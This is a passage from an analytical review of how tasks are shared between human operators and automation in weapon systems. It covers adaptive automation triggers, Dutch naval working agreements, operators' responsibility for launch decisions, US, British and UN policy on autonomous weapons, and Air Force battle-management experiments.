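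Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo think that physiological measures, such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity, could trigger help quickly, but that nobody has reliably demonstrated them in rugged field conditions. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, are less optimistic about the measures' speed, because the body reacts only after the workload has risen. They also point out that an operator under strain may be making an extra effort and performing well.

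A model can predict workload from features of the situation, such as the number of unidentified tracks. This may let the computer help before the operator's performance falls, but the model predicts the same workload for a novice and a veteran unless the designer adjusts it. A hybrid trigger combines several of these methods to reduce the chance of a false alarm from any one of them.

Adaptable automation avoids guessing what the operator needs. It also makes changes easier to predict, since the operator orders them. But deciding what to delegate is another task, and an overloaded operator may not get round to it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe this as a trade-off between unpredictability when the system is in charge and extra workload when the operator is.

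They recommend that early adaptive systems leave decision authority with the operator. The system could ask permission to take a task, or announce that it will take the task unless the operator objects. These are the approval and veto modes, applied to the division of work rather than to a launch. The recommendations also allow some protective responses without permission, and let operators choose other conditions for automation before the mission. Choosing in advance seems the best compromise for weapons, because the operator has time to think about authority before the busy period starts.

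Every shift of a task between operator and computer can cause confusion. Both may act on the same track, or the operator may assume the computer is handling a track when it isn't. A person can also give an order that makes sense in one mode while the weapon is in another, as the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 showed.

The threshold can make this worse. Suppose a computer takes over identification from the operator when there are more than 25 tracks and returns it when there are fewer. If the number hovers around 25, the task could switch between them every few seconds. A designer could prevent this by having the computer return the task only when the number falls below 15, and only after showing the operator which tracks it identified and on what evidence.

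Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces*, propose an order for interface changes in systems that control drone swarms. The interface should first bring workload to a manageable level, then improve situation awareness, and only then help the operator judge how far to trust the automation. They reason that an overloaded operator can't absorb the information needed for the later steps. Because each change interrupts the work, they favour changes that help most and disrupt least.

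### A Dutch system with limits agreed in advance

*Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) presents one of the most detailed military designs for shifting tasks between operator and computer. It is for a warship whose crew must keep track of every aircraft and vessel nearby. The Dutch design divides the work by task and by track, rather than moving all identification to the computer, because an airliner on its usual route is much easier to identify than a silent aircraft heading for the ship. The computer might identify the airliner while the operator identifies the silent aircraft.

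The computer assesses every track all the time, whether or not it is responsible for it. It stores its conclusions separately from the operator's, so each has a complete picture and the system can compare them. De Greef and Arciszewski describe four levels of automation based on this arrangement:

- At the *advice* level, the operator can look up the computer's conclusion.
- At the *consent* level, the computer also alerts the operator when their conclusions differ.
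- At the *veto* level, the computer acts on its own conclusion but tells the operator, who can intervene.
- At the *system* level, the computer takes over the task entirely.

The name "consent" is slightly misleading, because this level compares two judgements, whereas approval mode asks a person to accept one.

This arrangement makes handovers easier. A handover changes whose assessment the ship's actions are based on. The computer has already assessed the track when it takes over, so it doesn't have to start from nothing. When the operator takes the track back, the earlier human assessment is still available, although it may be out of date.

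Arciszewski and colleagues add "working agreements", in which the user sets a lower and an upper limit on automation beforehand. The system can adapt only between those limits, so it can't take responsibility that the user wanted to keep. An invented set of agreements for a frigate might look like this:

| Kind of track | Limits for identification | Limits for engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in a civil corridor | Advice to system | Advice only |
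| Unknown aircraft elsewhere | Advice to consent | Advice only |
| Small boat | Advice to veto | Advice only |
| Apparent missile approaching the ship | Consent to veto | Consent to veto |

On a quiet watch, the frigate's crew identify the airliners themselves, which keeps them familiar with the traffic. When 20 more tracks appear, the computer takes over identifying the airliners so that the crew can concentrate on the unknown aircraft. However busy the crew become, the computer can't fire at an airliner or an unknown aircraft on its own. The computer's role also has a lower limit, so for an apparent missile it always warns the crew if its assessment differs from theirs.

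Working agreements limit what the computer may do with each kind of track, but they don't ensure that it classifies the track correctly. If it misclassifies a returning fighter as a missile, as Patriot did, the last row allows automatic fire at the fighter. As with Patriot's firing modes, a cautious crew would add a condition that doesn't depend on the classification.

### When the Dutch system steps in

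De Greef and Arciszewski distinguish two kinds of help. Local aiding deals with one neglected track. For example, an aircraft may come within a set distance of the ship before anyone has identified it, or a missile may get so close that a defensive weapon will soon be unable to engage it. The operator may only be distracted, not overloaded. Global aiding responds to general overload by moving some less critical work to the computer, and returns it to the operator when the workload falls.

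Global aiding uses a hybrid trigger. One part estimates workload from the number of tracks, the number of difficult tracks, and how often the operator has to switch between tasks or tracks. The other detects falling performance from the operator's reaction times and the number of differences between the operator's picture and the computer's.

Disagreement with the computer is a reasonable sign of overload, since an overloaded operator's picture of the situation soon goes out of date. But an operator may also disagree because of information the computer lacks. The system could then misclassify good judgement as overload and take over work just when the operator's knowledge is most valuable. Combining disagreement with reaction times reduces this risk, and an upper limit on automation reduces the harm if it happens. Letting operators mark a disagreement as deliberate would also help.

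De Greef and Arciszewski tested the load estimate with 18 students, who handled scenarios with 9, 19 or 34 tracks. The busier scenarios also contained more tracks that behaved in a hostile way. Students' ratings of their workload rose clearly with each busier scenario. This supports counting tracks as a rough guide to workload, though some rise was to be expected with nearly four times as many tracks.

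In a test with eight officers of the Royal Netherlands Navy, smuggling scenarios contained more ambiguous tracks than conventional warfare scenarios. The officers took longer to respond in the smuggling scenarios and left more tracks waiting for identification, but they did not report a higher workload. They seem to have kept the work manageable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship. One officer said his workload "should have been five", the maximum, because he hadn't finished everything.

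An operator who has quietly dropped part of the job may not feel overloaded, and so may never ask adaptable automation for help. For the same reason, a system should not rely only on operators' own ratings. The computer can also count the unidentified tracks, which show the work left undone.

*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* evaluated the adaptive system itself, also with eight naval officers, and found an overall efficiency gain of 60%, or 65% in the more complicated scenarios, with no negative side effects. This is some of the better evidence for adaptive automation in weapon control, because the gain is large and the participants were professionals. But eight people are too few to rule out rare handover mistakes. A mistake that happens once in 50 runs would have a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 runs.

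### Comparing adaptive help with constant help

There is little reason to accept the extra complexity of an adaptive system unless it does better than the same automation left on all the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a reconnaissance experiment that made this comparison. Participants supervised one air vehicle and one ground vehicle while answering messages and watching a map for changes. They worked without automatic target recognition, with it switched on at a fixed point, or with it switched on only if they had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

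Fixed and adaptive automation both reduced workload and helped participants notice changes. Participants detected changes better with adaptive help than with fixed help, and their answers to questions about the situation followed the same pattern. This is a little surprising, because the adaptive group received no more automation than the fixed group and possibly less. Perhaps participants who were coping well benefited from continuing to identify targets themselves.

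The researchers measured awareness and workload, not whether participants caught the computer's wrong identifications, and the participants did not have to decide whether to fire. The result is therefore more relevant to sharing surveillance work than to sharing authority over a weapon. A study of military air traffic controllers by Hilburn and colleagues, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also describe, supports the same limited conclusion. The controllers' workload was lower when a descent-planning aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

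*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer et al., 2026) introduces STAR-SKY, a flight simulator for studying how pilots share tasks with AI that is closer to combat than the earlier testbeds. The participant flies a Rafale fighter, attacks ground targets, refuels in the air and avoids missiles and prohibited airspace. Participants fly without assistance in the reference condition and can switch on a simplified autopilot in the manual condition. In the dynamic condition, an AI recommends taking over the altitude and heading, and the participant can accept or refuse.

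| Average result | Reference | Manual | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness, out of 5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Paul and colleagues give no number of participants, measure of variation or significance test for these encouraging pilot-study averages. The smallest sample that fits the figures is eight flights in each condition with three targets per flight. If that was the sample, pilots missed two of 24 strikes with the dynamic system and three of 24 with the autopilot, a difference of one strike.

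Practice may also have contributed. Participants flew essentially the same mission six times, listed in the order reference, manual, dynamic, then the same again. If they flew in that order, they had the most practice in each set of three when they reached the dynamic flight. A larger study could vary the order from pilot to pilot.

Even a larger study with these conditions wouldn't isolate the benefit of adaptation. The AI in the dynamic condition could fly the aircraft to its next goal, while the simplified autopilot only controlled altitude and heading. Pilots may have done better because they had a more capable autopilot rather than because it offered help at the right time. A fairer test would give both groups the same autopilot and vary only who decides when to use it.

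The pilot study also provides little evidence about authority over weapons, since the AI took over flying and the pilot could always refuse. Paul and colleagues envisage another mode in which the AI takes control without waiting for the pilot when time is very short. They did not include that mode in the comparison, although a mistaken or badly timed handover could do the most harm there.

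## Responsibility and legal limits on automating weapon decisions

If a battery launches a missile because nobody pressed "hold" in time, someone still has to be accountable for the result. Cummings worried that a computer could make operators feel the decision was not theirs. Other researchers have tried to calculate the operator's share of the decision. Governments have written rules that reserve part of the decision for people, but the rules usually don't specify which part.

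### How an interface can distance an operator from a lethal decision

Cummings uses "moral buffer" for something that lets people distance themselves morally from what they do. It may be an object, such as a screen, or a process, such as an automated recommendation. The buffer makes it less clear who is acting, so the operator can more easily disown the outcome. Cummings relates it to the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of moral disengagement, in which people suspend their moral disapproval so that they can do something reprehensible. A moral buffer can make this disengagement easier, perhaps without the operator noticing.

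Distance is the most obvious source. A Tomahawk controller may be 1,000 miles from the target and knows that people there may die, but doesn't see or hear it happen. Cummings feared that the new missile would make this worse because a controller could redirect it within minutes, without the deliberation that went into older Tomahawk strikes, which took months to plan.

The interface's style may add to the effect. Cummings describes a military planning tool whose help feature was a happy cartoon dog, and argues that making the task seem more fun is the wrong way to reduce planners' stress.

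A recommendation can also act as a buffer if the operator comes to see the computer as an authority. Airline pilots sometimes ask "Why did it do that?" about their flight computer, as though it had intentions. Research that Cummings cites links this habit to automation that has a lot of authority but gives little feedback.

Cummings's clearest example is APACHE, a system hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but an overworked doctor who has seen it give good advice many times might start following it by default. The doctor could then say that the computer had made the decision to end life support, and a missile operator could likewise say that the computer had made the decision to launch.

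### What Milgram, Grossman and 29 students can show

Cummings supports the argument about distance with Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give a man stronger and stronger electric shocks when he made mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the man was acting. Cummings reports that 70% of participants refused when they could see him, compared with 35% when he was in another room.

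These figures include everyone who stopped before the strongest shock, and many of them had already given weaker ones. The 70% comes from a version in which participants had to press the man's hand onto a metal plate. When he was in the same room but they didn't have to touch him, 60% stopped. The effect of distance is still large, but some of it came from having to touch the victim.

Milgram's participants also faced a different moral problem than weapon operators do. They believed an innocent man was suffering and had to decide whether to disobey. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them, so they needed better information more than greater sympathy for the target.

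The experiments also do not show that a computer has the authority of a human experimenter. When Milgram's experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants continued to the strongest shock. Authority seems to be much weaker when the person giving orders is not in the room, and it is unclear how a recommendation on a screen would compare.

Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, provides evidence closer to combat. He argues that resistance to killing declines with distance, from hand-to-hand fighting to bombing and artillery, and that almost nobody refuses to fire from long range. But bomber and artillery crews also work in groups, follow a drill and rarely see an individual victim, so distance isn't the only difference. Grossman's wider argument draws on S. L. A. Marshall's claim that most American riflemen in the Second World War did not fire at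 the enemy, but historians have challenged that claim.

Even if Grossman is right, being willing to fire is different from being careless about the target. A controller who feels little distress might check the evidence as thoroughly as one who feels a great deal. Distance is also a poor measure of what an operator sees. A drone crew on another continent may watch a person on video for hours, while a missile crew 30 kilometres from an aircraft sees only a symbol.

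The third piece of evidence is a set of interviews in which 29 male computer science undergraduates tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Cummings infers that if computers can weaken people's sense of their own responsibility, accountability will erode. The interviews don't establish that computers weaken this sense, because someone can blame a faulty computer and still feel fully responsible for having trusted it. The students also weren't operating a weapon, and interviews about responsibility may not predict what people do at a console.

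Cummings reports no test of the cartoon dog. A researcher could give trained planners the same tool with and without the dog, then compare how often they checked for civilians near the target. The automation bias experiments show that recommendations can change decisions, but they mostly measured mistakes rather than whether people felt responsible for them.

The moral buffer is therefore a plausible hypothesis about weapon operators, but the evidence for it is only indirect. Some precautions are still worth taking because they are easy or have other benefits. A designer can simply leave out the cartoon dog, and a map that shows the houses around an aimpoint helps the operator judge the strike whether or not it changes how the operator feels.

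### Measuring the operator's share of a decision

An operator may feel responsible for a launch but have had almost no influence on it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure that influence, which it calls causal responsibility. The model does not measure role responsibility, meaning the duties assigned to the operator. It estimates causal responsibility in advance, as an average over the situations a system is likely to encounter, rather than assigning blame for one event.

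The formula is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action the whole system takes, such as firing or holding fire. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a variable X with possible values x, each with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The vertical bar means "given", so the top of the fraction is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows everything the machine measured, concluded and selected. The model attributes all of it to the human. A score of 0 means that the machine's part completely determines the action, and a score of 1 means that the action is independent of the machine's part.

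For a weapon that classifies targets but leaves the final word to an operator, the formula becomes simpler. If Y is the machine's classification and X is the operator's choice, then

Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Suppose a console in approval mode labels 200 tracks hostile and 800 harmless. The operator approves launches against 198 of the tracks labeled hostile, refuses the other two, and never fires at a track labeled harmless.

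1. The operator fires at 19.8% of all tracks, so H(X) = −0.198 log₂ 0.198 − 0.802 log₂ 0.802, or about 0.718 bits.
2. A harmless label leaves no uncertainty, because the operator always holds fire. A hostile label leaves about 0.081 bits, because the operator approves 99% of the time. Only a fifth of the tracks have that label, so H(X | Y) = 0.2 × 0.081, or about 0.016 bits.
3. The operator's share is 0.016 / 0.718, or about 2%.

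The operator nominally made all 1,000 decisions, but anyone who knew the computer's labels could have predicted nearly every one of them.

The score measures influence, which can be good or bad. If the operator tossed a coin to decide whether to approve each hostile track, the score would rise to about 43%, but the decisions would be much worse. The score also falls when the operator and the computer agree for good reasons. An expert who ignored the labels and independently reached the same 998 answers would still score 2%. Even with a low score, the operator's influence can matter a great deal, as it would if the two refusals saved two airliners.

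Douer and Meyer used the model to calculate how the operator's share of responsibility depends on the abilities of the operator and the computer. They assumed that a fifth of the objects were targets, and that the operator and the computer each observed a different property of every object. They measured ability by how far apart targets and other objects appeared on average, in standard deviations. The operator's share was below 20% when the computer's ability was more than twice the operator's, and close to zero when it was more than three times the operator's. When the operator's ability was at least three times the computer's, the operator had nearly all the responsibility.

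When the operator and computer were equally capable, the operator's share of responsibility was 40% to 60% if both were good at the task, and 60% to 80% if both were poor, because the computer's advice was then hardly worth using. The operator's share also rose when the two had very different priorities. Even if the computer was three times as capable, an operator whose threshold for firing was very different from the computer's could have a share of 40% to 50%.

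Douer and Meyer found that approval mode and veto mode can give the operator the same share of responsibility, because the operator has the same information and the final word in each. This seems to contradict the distinction between the two modes, but their model leaves out time and assumes a rational operator who knows how good the computer is and always makes a choice. The modes are alike under those conditions, but they can differ in practice because a real operator sometimes does nothing.

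The model is most useful for identifying operators who have a formal role but contribute very little. Douer and Meyer warn that such an operator can become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when the system fails. They argue that people have a substantial share of the responsibility only if they add something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. As machines improve, Douer and Meyer see a choice between removing the operator and limiting the automation, because a compromise may keep people in the loop only to satisfy a regulation.

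That choice is too stark for weapons whose errors are rare and severe. An operator with a 2% share may be worth keeping if that 2% consists of the launches that would have killed friendly pilots. A designer should therefore consider which decisions the operator changes as well as the score.

### American and British policy

The US Department of Defense issued its first formal policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The directive, which was revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require a person to approve every shot, so a captain who switches a ship's defences to automatic during a missile attack may have exercised appropriate judgment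 by deciding when to do it.

Under the directive, senior officials must generally review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised autonomous weapons used for local defence, such as protecting a base or a ship, from this review, but it doesn't ban other autonomous weapons. Douer and Meyer, writing when the 2012 version was in force, instead describe the policy as restricting supervised autonomous weapons to local defence.

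The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that shows them the system's status, and that gives clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The status requirement would have helped the crew of the Gettysburg, who didn't know that their identification equipment had failed, provided that "status" covered that equipment.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was still current in mid-2026. In July, Tan argued that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul, and the defence bill then before the Senate would keep the phrase. Designers can therefore work from it for now, although the definitions around it may change.

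British policy on human control of weapons sounded stricter around 2020 than it did in 2022. Douer and Meyer summarise the earlier position as a commitment to keep weapons always under human control and to have no offensive system that could attack without involving a person. In 2022, the Ministry of Defence called instead for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which could mean real-time supervision or limits that someone sets beforehand. Under the later wording, it might be enough for an operator to be able to veto each launch, or for a commander to set only the area and duration of an attack.

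### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 they agreed that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, but this principle gives designers little guidance on how to design the console.

Later drafts addressed design more directly. In September 2025, delegates were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed ways to provide it. States should limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. They should also ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human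 intervention, and that people can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself.

That draft also calls for measures to mitigate automation bias as far as possible and for "understandable human-machine interfaces", two of the main subjects of interface research. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the measures to help users understand a system as a key part of meaningful human control. But the draft includes no test of whether users understand the system. A manufacturer could point to clear labels and a training course, while a stricter government might want evidence that crews notice wrong recommendations.

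In September 2026, the government experts adopted a report that describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this description depends on what the combination can do. Read literally, it would cover a Patriot battery even while the crew has it in approval mode, because the battery can also fire automatically.

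The report also dropped an earlier requirement that the parts be "functionally integrated". A sensor or computer somewhere on a network might then count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could help find a target. A government might have to include the software behind a targeting display in its legal review of the weapon, even if the software cannot fire anything.

A console that can only recommend targets appears to fall outside the description if a person has to fire. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, similarly distinguishes autonomous weapons from artificial intelligence that only draws a human operator's attention to objects. This is a reasonable legal boundary, but much of the evidence of harm from wrong advice concerns systems that would still be permitted. Rules for autonomous weapons could therefore have almost no effect on how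 systems rank targets.

Campaigners and the Red Cross wanted more from the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report did not fully reflect the progress in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Morales (2026) was more critical, writing in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* that the UN had defined the weapons but weakened control over them.

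In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed two additions to the draft that preceded the report: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary use. Unlike a missile, the bus might be a lawful target when someone enters it into the system but protected by the time the weapon strikes.

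The second rule would suit air defence against missiles, but it wouldn't prevent the kind of error that destroyed the Tornado, because it relies on correct classification. The bus example suggests that it would be useful for an armed drone's display to show how long ago someone last confirmed what a targeted vehicle was being used for.

On 21 November 2026, the treaty's members gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members put off deciding whether it will be binding. All 128 parties have to agree. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, but the United States preferred voluntary ones and Russia argued that existing law was enough. According to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'*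 (2026), some observers want states to consider a separate process that wouldn't need everyone's consent.

The November decision therefore gives designers a timetable but no new requirements. A weapon that enters development now may still be in service long after 2028, so it makes sense to build in adjustable limits on targets, area and duration, which the drafts already included.

| Design question | US directive | British policy since 2022 | UN draft of December 2025 |
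|---|---|---|---|
| May the computer fire unless the operator objects? | Yes for local defence; other uses generally need senior review | Possibly, if human involvement suits the context | Yes, within limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements |
| How long must the operator have to object? | No figure | No figure | No figure, but people must be able to deactivate the weapon in time or it must disable itself |
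| May the computer recommend one target? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with measures against automation bias |
| What must the display provide? | Clear controls and system status | No detailed specification in the policy | An interface that people can understand |

Designers still need trials with crews to determine whether ten seconds is enough for an approval at the port's missile battery and whether the Tomahawk display should rank the missiles, because none of these rules covers either question.

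### Control during an attack and command before it

Campaigners and the ICRC prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". As Douer and Meyer summarise it, commanders and operators should have enough information to make conscious decisions and be able to intervene, and designers should make this possible. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that inherently operate without such control or that target people, and requires such control for all other autonomous weapons.

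This standard is difficult to meet when an attack is too fast for anyone to follow or too slow for anyone to stay attentive throughout. The philosopher Kate Devitt has proposed "meaningful human command" for such cases, comparing it to an advance care directive, in which a patient decides ahead of time which treatments doctors may give. A commander would similarly deliberate before an operation and record what an autonomous weapon may do and under what conditions.

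The Dutch working agreements for a warship do something similar on a smaller scale. A designer aiming for meaningful human control would focus on the crew's screen during the attack and give the crew the evidence and time to stop a shot. Meaningful human command would shift the focus to the earlier screen, where the commander sets the limits and should be able to see their consequences. That screen could replay last month's traffic and show which aircraft the proposed limits would have allowed the computer to engage.

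Command is the more realistic standard against a ballistic missile, because nobody can do much thinking in the last few seconds, but it requires the commander to foresee the circumstances. Someone who authorises automatic fire at missiles has not knowingly authorised fire at a friendly fighter that the display shows as a missile. Advance instructions, like algorithms, can fail in situations nobody foresaw, so command works best as an addition to control. If the crew have even a minute, they should still be able to use that time.

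### The laws of war as a test of function allocation

One design proposal is to judge a task allocation by whether each member of the human–machine team can uphold the laws of war in its tasks. This extends Feigh and Pritchett's basic requirement that each person or machine be able to do every task it is given.

A machine can't have legal duties. The UN draft of December 2025 states that the law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals. But the tasks given to software can make it impossible for people to fulfil their own legal duties. The draft names three principles that apply to any attack. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must take precautions, including cancelling an attack if they discover that the target is wrong. The table applies these principles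 to the port's missile battery.

| Legal duty | An allocation that fails | A possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | The crew approves targets but sees only a threat score | Show the transponder reply, height and heading beside the score |
| Proportionality | The computer chooses where to intercept without considering where debris will fall | Add populated areas to its rules, and show the crew the likely debris area |
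| Precautions | The crew has an abort key, but the console reports launches only in a log | Announce each launch while the crew can still abort it |

The test also applies to people who don't operate the console. A commander who chooses veto mode needs to know which aircraft the software tends to misclassify, and the engineers who know this need a way to tell the commander. In 2003, Patriot's testers knew that it sometimes misclassified tracks, but the training courses didn't cover the problem. By this standard, the allocation of tasks was defective before the crews arrived in Iraq.

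An allocation can pass the test and still be poor. The law generally judges a decision by the information reasonably available at the time, so a crew may act lawfully and still shoot down a friendly aircraft. Two lawful designs may also differ greatly in workload or in how often crews make mistakes. The test is more useful for finding duties assigned to someone who lacks the information, authority or time to carry them out. For example, if the operator has to cancel a mistaken attack but needs 15 seconds to recognise the mistake, and the missile arrives in 10 seconds, the designer has to provide the warning earlier or give the task to something faster.

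## Is identifying the tasks to keep human as important as finding those to automate?

Cummings and Guerlain drew their claim from a single decision, the choice of a Tomahawk to redirect in flight. Extending it to air defences and armed drones takes a more general argument, which runs as follows:

1. When a computer carries out one step of a decision, the operator may not learn something that a later step requires.
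2. Some facts that bear on the decision never reach the algorithm.
3. Operators often accept wrong advice, so having a person approve the result doesn't reliably make up for what the computer lacked.
4. A designer who asks only what a machine can do will overlook these problems, because the answer describes the machine and not the job left to the operator.
5. A design therefore needs an explicit list of tasks to keep under human control, as well as a list of tasks to automate.

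Cummings and Guerlain make the points about hidden knowledge, missing facts and wrong advice. The point about the designer's question is also necessary, because without it a designer could accept that automation has drawbacks and use less of it, still leaving the operator with whatever tasks weren't automated.

None of these problems affects every task. The search for candidate Tomahawks hid nothing the operator needed later, and West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did. Cummings and Guerlain favour high levels of automation for "rigid tasks that require no flexibility in decision-making" if the system is unlikely to fail. The argument requires only that such problems be common and serious enough for a designer to check each task for them, and the experiments and the mistaken shootdowns support that.

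### Four reasons to keep a task

A task may belong with the human operator because the machine cannot do it, does it unreliably, should not do it or is not allowed to do it. Better technology can remove some of these reasons but not others.

| Reason for keeping the task | Example | What would remove the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The machine cannot do it | Taking account of a warning that arrived by telephone | Giving the computer the information and software that can use it |
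| The machine does it unreliably | Telling a returning fighter from a missile | Realistic tests in which the machine does better than the crew |
| The machine should not do it | Deciding how much risk to civilians a target justifies | A change in people's moral views |
| The machine may not do it | Ordering a cyber attack that only a senior commander can authorise | A change in the law or in orders |

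What machines cannot do changes quickly, so a designer who relies on such a limit should expect to check it again. Cummings and Guerlain thought that programmers generally couldn't build an intelligence forecast into an algorithm. Planning software can now work from written briefings, so this reason for keeping a task human increasingly applies only to facts that nobody has written down or passed on. Other limits remain. *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today".

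The reliability of automation also changes. Cummings argued in 2019, in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that people still had to identify moving targets. Computer vision could fail on a vehicle in an unusual position, such as a bus on its side, and such positions are common on battlefields. Seven years later, Damchik told Mitchell's audience that automated target recognition had "really earned its place". He gave no error rates, and he was describing help for analysts rather than a weapon that picks its own targets. Still, anyone who left target recognition to people because of the limits of 2019 technology has good reason to test automation again.

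A task given to automation can also return to the operator. Cummings wrote in *Man versus machine or man + machine?* (2014) that skill-based tasks were the best candidates for automation if the sensors performed well enough. When a sensor fails, as the identification equipment did on the Gettysburg, the computer may no longer be fit for a task it did well the day before.

Moral reasons for keeping a task human are more durable, but some of them are concerns about reliability. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general quoted by Task & Purpose, distinguishes AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, from AI that controls it. A designer can test such a distinction by imagining a machine that never makes a mistake. If people would let that machine take control, their objection was about errors, and better machines may remove it. Those who would still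 refuse believe that a person must answer for each decision to kill, a question that test results can't settle.

Legal and organisational limits don't depend on ability. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the service's recent battle management experiments. Ohlund says an air battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber attack and can only prepare the options for a general. A new order could change this overnight, without any improvement in the people or the software.

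There can be several reasons to keep the same task human. A crew may keep the decision to fire at aircraft because the computer misidentifies them, because the commander thinks a person should decide, and because orders require it. Better identification would remove only the first reason. The designer should therefore record the reasons beside each task and say what would justify reviewing them. Otherwise, engineers who upgrade the system ten years later can't tell whether a task was kept human because of a technical limitation or a moral choice.

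### Dividing command into 52 decisions

Planning is the hardest test for the argument. Cummings and Guerlain left comparing options to people because it seemed to need human judgement, but software now writes plans of attack. Much of the public evidence comes from three US Air Force experiments in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

The sprints follow the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. It is closer to a map of the decisions commanders and their staffs make than to an AI, although Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* calls it one. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the model dates from 2022 and breaks command and control into 52 subfunctions. Each one describes a specific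 choice and the information needed to make it. They fall into four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. Battle management, which means directing forces during an operation, has 13 subfunctions.

The 13 functions form a sequence. "Perceive actionable entity" determines what could be done about something on the battlefield, such as attacking an enemy launcher or resupplying a friendly unit. If the action is an attack, "match effectors" finds the best available weapon. "Generate battle courses of action" then builds a plan around that weapon, including the refuelling, reconnaissance and jamming that the attack needs.

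Like Rasmussen's decision ladder, the model lays out the steps without specifying who will perform them. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed it, said it could identify both the tasks best suited to machines and "those that require human intervention", according to Brown in *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war*.

The tasks to automate have received more attention than the tasks to keep human. The Air Force hopes to have software built specifically for each subfunction, while public descriptions of the human share are much vaguer and mention moral judgement, strategy, context and creative solutions. None of them identifies one of the 13 functions, or part of one, that should not be automated. A programmer could start work from the description of "match effectors", but an interface designer couldn't tell from the phrase "moral judgement" on which screen the operator should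 make that judgement or what information the screen should show.

### The three sprints of 2025

| Sprint | Function tested | Who took part | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Perceive actionable entity | Four companies and a military coding team, with US and Canadian battle managers | Decisions seven times faster, with errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, July | Match effectors | Six companies and a military team, with US battle managers | Answers in under ten seconds and 30 times more options, with accuracy on a par with people's |
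| DASH 3, September | Generate battle courses of action | Six companies and a military team, with US, Canadian and British operators | 97% of the best software's options were valid, compared with 48% of people's |

Henley (2025) describes DASH 1 in the official account *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with software that the teams had written during the two-week event, and assessors compared speed and accuracy. With the software, the average decision took a seventh of the time. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions.

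Because everyone worked without the software first, practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain a seven-fold difference. The claim about errors is harder to judge, because "on par with human error" could mean that both error rates were low or that both were high.

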